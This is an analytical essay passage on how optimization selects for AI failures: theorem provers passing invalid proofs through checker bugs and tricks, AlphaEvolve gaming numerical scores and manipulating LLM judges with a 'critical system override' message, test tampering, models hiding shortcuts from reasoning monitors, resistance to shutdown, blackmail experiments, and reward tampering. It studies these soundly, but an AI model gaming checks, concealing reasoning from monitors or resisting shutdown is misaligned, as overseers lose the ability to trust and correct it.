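A bug in proof-checking software can let an invalid proof of any theorem pass, and some proving systems have used such a bug. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes how older versions of Lean let a command named "apply?" report success without completing the proof. At least three proofs claimed by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed this way. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) examines another attempt, by the model's 7-billion-parameter version. It looks like an ordinary proof by induction, but at the hardest step it tries several legitimate methods and then falls back on "apply?". A valid proof would have scored just as well, so the bug mattered only where the model couldn't find a valid proof.

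Some tricks don't require a bug. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists several, including replacing the theorem with a trivial one of the same name, adding an absurd axiom, and making Lean stop processing the file before it reaches the theorem. Comparing the proved statement with a trusted copy and listing the axioms the proof uses will catch these tricks.

The most serious case in 2026 involved a bug in Lean's kernel. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it exploited a missing check in the kernel. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, by exploiting a different bug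 there.

Two checkers give less protection against a search than against a single false proof. Suppose each checker independently passes one false proof in 1,000. A single false proof then has a one-in-a-million chance of passing both, but a search that tries a million of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. More checkers still help, because each additional one makes the search a thousand times longer.

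Lean's developers, led by de Moura, wrote a fix within an hour of the report that isolated the bug. An AI system from OpenAI then found more mistakes in the kernel. Nanoda had caught all of them, and the developers corrected them. In September, Ilunga showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that Lean could mark a nonsense proof as correct because of a bug in how it handles text, found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. That bug was outside the kernel and affected version 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. But the case for the Riemann proof doesn't depend on that one program, because separately written kernels also accepted it.

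### One search, several checkers

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that sometimes found loopholes in its checking programs, shows most clearly how much depends on the checker. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* applied it to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. In eleven dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, beating the previous record of 592.

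On the first problem, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and a program scored it by approximate numerical integration. AlphaEvolve always eventually cheated by proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the approximation and got an impossibly high score. On closely related problems, it could propose only functions made of flat steps of fixed width, which the program could integrate reliably, and it set new records. One record-setting function had 50,000 steps and was also highly irregular, so people could not have told from its appearance that it was valid.

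The researchers could recognize the cheat because earlier mathematicians had proved that no function could score above 0.411 on that problem. The best known function scored about 0.37. If AlphaEvolve had exploited the integration only slightly and scored 0.38, the result would have looked like a new record until somebody checked it with a better method.

They learned to close loopholes in advance. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, they required every contact to fall inside a fixed cube, so that rounding errors wouldn't make nearly parallel cylinders count as touching. For another problem, they built a slower checker that used exact fractions.

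In one experiment, cheap language models replaced the numerical checker. The models played three guards in a logic puzzle. AlphaEvolve had to write questions for the guards and earned whatever prize lay behind the door it chose. It soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the guards misunderstood complicated questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then turned to manipulation and eventually won $110 every time with a message that announced "a critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth.

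The optimizer that found genuine mathematical results also manipulated a judge when the judge could be fooled and honest questions scored lower. This happened in an artificial game with weak models, so it doesn't show how easily an optimizer could manipulate people or stronger models. But much ordinary work depends on judges that can be fooled rather than on exact arithmetic.

### Failures that never enter the record

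Dantzig's diet program never went into use, and people who count successful applications of linear programming don't count it. They also miss other bad objectives that developers repaired or abandoned before release. These omissions make optimization look safer than it is. Krakovna's list of specification gaming has the opposite bias because it leaves out the systems that worked.

Suppose 1,000 teams each build an optimizer. Six hundred start with a good objective, 350 with one whose fault shows in the first results, and 50 with one whose fault nobody can see. The teams repair 250 of the visible faults and abandon the other 100 projects. An observer then finds 900 systems that all seem to work, even though 40% of the original objectives were faulty and 50 of the 900 systems still have a faulty one.

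Optimists can fairly reply that people repair systems as they build them, so the finished systems are the ones to judge. This is also why Garfinkel's dust-minimizing robot never reaches the shops. Repairs also accumulate. Dantzig traces the use of upper bounds on variables in linear programming to the limit he put on bouillon cubes, and Lean's developers added the Collatz exploit to their permanent tests. Stronger AI can also help, as OpenAI's system did by searching the kernel for mistakes.

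Pessimists can answer that every one of these repairs began when somebody noticed a fault, and the record supports this. Hundreds of gallons of vinegar and a score above a proven maximum are hard to miss. Lean has an even better check, because a proof of a contradiction shows that something is broken even if nobody yet understands what. A city plan or a company's strategy has no equivalent. The successes are good evidence that people correct the faults they can see, but we can't use them to estimate how many faults people miss, since a system with a hidden fault counts as a success.

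### How much does open-ended work resemble chess?

The table compares these systems with a coding assistant that works on a customer's computers.

| System | Does the score capture the goal? | What can it affect while it works? | What exposes a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Completely | The board | The result of the game |
| Linear program | Partly | Nothing until people carry out the plan | People who read the plan |
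| AlphaFold | Nearly | Nothing | Laboratory experiments |
| Theorem prover | Completely, if the statement is right | A file | The kernel, and experts who read the statement |
| Coding assistant | Partly | Files, servers and other people | Tests, and users who may notice much later |

Like Dantzig's linear program, the coding assistant optimizes an incomplete score. Dantzig could read the program's menu before acting on it, but an agent that takes thousands of actions a day leaves little time for anyone to review each one first, and some actions can't be undone.

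Developers can make some of this work more like theorem proving. If a company states formally what a program must do, a proof checker can reject any version that doesn't do it. The remaining risk is that the specification is wrong, as with Yang–Mills. But the Yang–Mills committee had five experts who spent weeks on one theorem about a well-studied subject. Few companies could put that much effort into every request, and nobody knows how to write a formal specification for goals such as readable code or good advice.

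An exact goal with a reliable checker doesn't limit what a system does to reach it. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine 13 million lines of AI-written Lean code, he ran it in a sandbox, because code that proves a theorem can in principle also delete files. In AISI's security exercise, Mythos 5 had a goal about as exact as checkmate, but it also had internet access, and some of its actions affected people outside the exercise.

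## Which conceivable failures does optimization select for?

A coding assistant could flatter its user, rig the tests, take over a server to get more computing power, or delete a customer's files out of spite. Optimization does not favor these failures equally. How much it favors each one depends partly on whether the failure raises the score, whether the search can reach it, whether an evaluator would notice and penalize it, and whether it survives changes of environment.

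### Applying the questions

The first two questions cover the three conditions for selection: that a failure is among the options, is common enough to turn up, and outscores acceptable behavior. The third matters because developers can lower the score of any failure they catch. If a failure adds g to the score, and an evaluator notices it with probability q and then subtracts c, the average change in score is

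g − qc

Optimization favors a failure if the reward it adds is greater than the penalty for getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If rigging a test adds 0.3 to the reward and getting caught subtracts 1, training favors rigging unless evaluators catch at least 30% of cases. When two versions of a trick add the same reward, training favors the one that evaluators notice less often.

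The fourth question is what happens when the tasks change, during training or after release. Some habits persist after they stop being useful. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to collect shields as protection from monsters and kept collecting them in places without monsters. Other tricks depend on a detail of one training task and disappear when that detail does.

The table gives answers for an assistant that a company trains with automatic tests and human ratings. These answers are judgments, although Apollo Research's framework for training pressures may eventually let researchers replace some of them with measurements.

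| Failure | Raises the score? | Can the search reach it? | Would an evaluator notice? | Survives a new environment? | Favored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Yes, with human raters | Easily | Seldom | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering with tests | Yes, on hard tasks | If the tests are open to changes | If someone looks | Partly | Yes, until developers close the loophole |
| Neglected side effects | If avoiding them costs points | Easily | Only the ones they check for | Often | Often |
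| Concealing a shortcut | If evaluators penalize shortcuts they see | Easily | Seldom | Probably | Yes |
| Literal reading of commands | No, with human raters | Easily | Almost always | Unlikely | No |
| Seizing resources or resisting shutdown | Sometimes | Small cases only | Large cases, usually | Unknown | Small cases, sometimes |
| Taking control of the reward signal | Yes, up to the maximum | If the signal is exposed | Not if the system hides it | If the model pursues reward | Where it is possible |
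| Malice with no payoff | No | Yes | Often | Unlikely | No |

### Flattery and other easy wins

Flattery does well on all four questions. People flatter one another in the text that models learn from, raters tend to like praise, and flattery is hard to catch because the person who should notice it enjoys it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

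Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* treats this as one case of a general drift towards goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can find ways to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, because they either do or don't. It is much less useful for helping them work out whether they *should*. The essay gives similar pairs, such as reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, or raising someone's stated satisfaction with life and helping them live well. Machine learning makes both goals in each pair easier to pursue, but Christiano expects it to help much more with the measurable one.

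In his account, people at first notice the problems and improve the measures. Later, the systems become too complicated for people to judge, so people leave correcting them to other systems, which developers have also trained on something measurable. Companies profit by manipulating customers, and police forces hide crimes they failed to prevent. Many people sense that something is wrong, but there may be no single moment when everyone agrees.

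The first part of this account is well supported, since it describes overoptimization in institutions rather than in a language model. The later part depends on the assumption that our ability to check results improves more slowly than our ability to produce them, which isn't true in every field. For example, Lean's kernel can check a 17-million-line proof that no person could read. But no comparable tool can check whether a police force has prevented crime, so the essay's pessimism is more convincing for policing.

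### Tests and side effects

Tampering with tests raises the score most on tasks that a model can't solve honestly. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers can therefore make this failure less common, as one would expect, since tampering leaves evidence in the files.

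Whether tampering survives a change of environment depends partly on who the model thinks is checking. According to *Why do models task game*, an August 2026 investigation, DeepSeek v4 Pro decides whether to game a task based partly on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. These beliefs correspond to q and g in the formula. A model that takes them into account will tamper less where it expects a good check, so its behavior under a good check is a poor guide to its behavior under weaker ones.

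Tampering can also spread to more serious cases. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports experiments in which models were trained on examples of reward hacking that did only minor harm. Successful hacking on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacking that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. The tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the step from minor to serious harm was smaller than it would be in real work. The models also learned from examples, not from reward.

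Optimization can produce side effects even when the assistant uses no tricks. If security work takes time and earns no points, an assistant scores higher by neglecting it, like the programming team with 100 hours to spend.

Some side effects do no harm until the surroundings change. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It chopped as fast as possible, which did no harm there, so an evaluator would have had nothing to penalize. In new environments, the agent destroyed the forest.

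### When the penalty fell on the reasoning

In October 2026, Google described a training run that accidentally made concealment more common. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. A model could then avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

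Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyzes a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

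If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 by the end. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the final 126. Silent shortcuts therefore roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. A developer who tracked only what the model said about hacking would have seen a large improvement while hacking increased.

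The formula shows why training favored concealing shortcuts over giving them up. The model loses the reward for passing if it gives up a shortcut on a hard task, but it loses little or nothing by leaving a sentence out of its reasoning. The penalty therefore selected more strongly against the sentence than against the shortcut.

The model might also have stopped discussing the trick simply because using it had become a habit. To check this, Google looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first one. However, this is one comparison between small runs, and Google inferred the hacking from features of the solutions.

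OpenAI had found something similar in 2025. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of the cases in which the model ended tests early to fake a pass, while a monitor that also read its reasoning caught 95%. When OpenAI penalized another model for what it wrote in its reasoning, the model cheated less but didn't stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned cheating. The penalty thus removed the evidence that had made reading the reasoning so useful to the monitor. Google says it does not penalize its models for what they write in their reasoning.

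That policy removes one pressure towards concealment but doesn't guarantee openness. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put hints about the answers into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

### Would an assistant take commands too literally?

In many of the classic stories, a machine does exactly what someone asked and not what they meant. Human ratings work against this, as Garfinkel argued. If a user asks for a shorter program and the assistant returns an empty file, the rater will notice at once and give it a low rating. So literalism fails both the first and third questions.

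Developers can train a system to follow common sense even though nobody can state precisely what common sense requires, because raters only need to recognize a good response. Garfinkel (2018) points out in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* that developers routinely train systems to do things nobody can specify precisely, such as recognizing faces or flying a helicopter.

The argument does not apply when a simple program gives the score. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. The agent found behavior that satisfied a badly written score. It never read a command, so it could not have taken "leave no dry tomatoes in view" too literally. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test when asked to make the tests pass may understand the request perfectly well, as o3 did when METR questioned it.

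Thorstad thinks that advanced systems will be much less prone to such mistakes because they understand what people want. When he suggested to GPT-4o that it might win a game by hoarding keys and ignoring the chests they opened, it explained why that would be a bad strategy. This understanding makes it easy to train a model to respond sensibly, but if the score favors hoarding keys, it also helps the model recognize that.

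### What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Resources and continued operation help with almost any task, so optimization might favor systems that seek them. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They defined power as an agent's average ability, across many possible reward functions, to achieve high reward from a given position. They then asked what the highest-scoring policy does for most reward functions.

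In their example, an agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. There are four states in which it could stay forever: shutdown, one state on the left and two on the right. Suppose the agent wants the highest average reward over a very long time. Take any list of rewards for the states and shuffle it in every possible way. Each of the four resting places is equally likely to receive the highest of the rewards that land on them, so shutdown beats the other three in at most a quarter of the shuffles. In at least three quarters, the best policy avoids shutdown. With k other resting places, the share is at least

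k / (k + 1)

With a million of them, at most about one shuffle in a million would make shutdown the best choice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, proved the three-quarters result, strengthening an earlier bound of one half. The paper also showed that the agent need not be optimal, as long as the process choosing its behavior is *retargetable*. Roughly, this means that changing a setting, such as the reward, can redirect the process from any outcome in a small set to several outcomes in a larger one. A program that always turns left, whatever its reward, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

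These results concern shares of possible rewards. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats optimal policies and learned policies in separate chapters. The theorem about optimal policies doesn't cover what gradient descent finds after limited training, and Turner later argued that trained networks need not pursue their reward at all. The result about retargetable processes is closer to actual training, because developers can train the same network for different tasks by changing the reward. But changing the reward can't steer a network towards an outcome that none of its attempts reaches. Developers also choose rewards deliberately, so if they reward an assistant for stopping when told to, it makes little difference that most other rewards would favor carrying on.

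Thorstad makes a related objection with an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large set of harmless connected states. The agent can never leave them and does nothing there but count sheep. In the example with three other resting places, a Dreamland of nine states would be the best destination in 75% of shuffles, compared with 25% for a single shutdown state. If the theorem predicts behavior, a developer could make an agent stop by adding states to its shutdown. If a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike, the number of states is a bad guide to what it will do. Either way, the count gives little reason to expect real systems to resist shutdown. Other counting arguments have the same weakness, as Bertrand's paradox shows.

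### When is power useful enough to predict?

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but doubts that this leads them to take power from people. An agent might have fewer options in a world where people have lost all power, because it would have fewer others to deal with. Bales and colleagues note that Gallow's negative results assume an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, so the results are as far from actual training as the theorems they are used against.

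Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. His agent faces a tree of choices and chance events and maximizes its expected utility, where utility measures how much it values an outcome. Even if we know nothing about the agent's goals, we can say that some positions are more useful to it than others. Suppose one position gives access to a company's code and a second gives access to both the code and the customer records. The second is at least as good for the agent whatever its goals, provided the extra access has no downside.

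Often, though, neither position includes the other. We can't rank the code against the customer records, for example, without knowing what the agent wants to do with them. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still be useful across goals. The idea of instrumental convergence is then true but doesn't tell us what the agent will do.

The claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek power is more predictive when the agent could gain nearly absolute power. If its favorite outcome is worth 1 and its least favorite 0, a plan with a 99% chance of letting it choose any outcome is worth at least 0.99. It will prefer another plan only if that one is worth at least as much. This holds for almost any goal, but only if the agent maximizes expected utility and has such a plan available. No existing model has been shown to meet both requirements. Tarsney, who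 makes this case, is skeptical of the argument that strong optimization must produce such agents.

Whether training favors an assistant that takes resources or control depends on how much it takes. Extra computing time can help the assistant finish a task, so training may favor taking it if nobody objects. OpenAI's models gained administrator control of an internal system in a similar way. Training can also favor resisting interruption. If operators stop 5% of attempts partway and a stopped attempt earns nothing, an assistant that prevents this raises its average reward by about 5%. The developer can remove that incentive by leaving interrupted attempts out of training.

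A takeover of a company or a country can't occur during ordinary training, so training can't reward it directly. A model would have to plan it later, or carry over a general habit of seeking control. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. These artificial scenarios show that current models can form such a plan, but they don't show that training favored it.

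Christiano describes a less direct route, in which a system that wants influence does well in training because doing well is a good way to get it. It would score about as well as a system that simply wants to do its job, so evaluators couldn't tell the two apart by score alone. If they then favor systems that seem trustworthy, the influence-seeker has a reason to seem trustworthy. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, though it seemed "very plausible" to him that they would arise by default. He notes, as one reassurance, that training modifies systems gradually, so it might produce one with roughly the right goals before the system is sophisticated enough to seek influence well.

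### Taking over the reward itself

An agent that controls its own score can score at least as high as it could with any other strategy. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try to do this. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward.

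The agent has to work out from experience what produces its reward. It may be the number on the box, as the designers intended, or whatever number the camera sees. Both theories fit the agent's experience so far. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera.

The test is worth running even if the agent thinks the camera theory is unlikely. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent gives that theory a 5% chance, and 1,000 steps remain. If the theory is right, the paper adds 0.4 to the reward at every step, or 400 in all, so the test is worth about 20 on average. If the theory is wrong, the agent loses at most about one step's reward. Once the agent finds that the paper works, it has a reason to protect the camera from anyone who might take the paper away, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expect a very capable agent to compete with people for the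 resources to do so.

They acknowledge that their assumptions are disputable. The agent must plan to maximize future reward, must be about as good as a person at forming theories, and must not start out strongly convinced of the theory its designers prefer. It also needs a long future, because with only 10 steps left the same test would be worth 0.2, which may be too little to justify running it. An assistant whose reward depends on a single short task is closer to that case.

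This argument is about agents that plan for reward, and whether trained models do so is still in dispute, as the tests on o3 and Olmo showed. Selection is a simpler route that doesn't require such planning. If one attempt in a million happens to overwrite the program that computes the reward, and so earns the maximum, training will reinforce whatever led to it. The second question gives developers most of their protection here, because they can run the reward program on a separate computer that the model can't reach. If the separation holds, this failure is impossible during training. The third question offers less protection, because a system that controls the score may also control the records an evaluator would check.

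### Malice with no payoff

Christiano's essay begins by setting aside the familiar picture of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. Selection gives a reason to agree, because deleting a customer's files out of spite takes time and spoils work that would have earned points. When a model does this on a properly scored task, training makes the behavior rarer. Stronger optimization helps here for the same reason it makes flattery worse, which is that it favors whatever scores well.

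If the malice has no effect on the score, training doesn't directly select for or against it, and its frequency depends on what the model learned from human writing, which contains plenty of spite. Malice could also develop as a side effect of other behavior that training rewards. In Anthropic's experiment with programming tasks, the model learned to sabotage safety research although only cheating had earned it a reward. Someone applying the four questions would have rated that sabotage as unlikely, because the questions cover each failure separately and don't help predict which failures a network will learn together.
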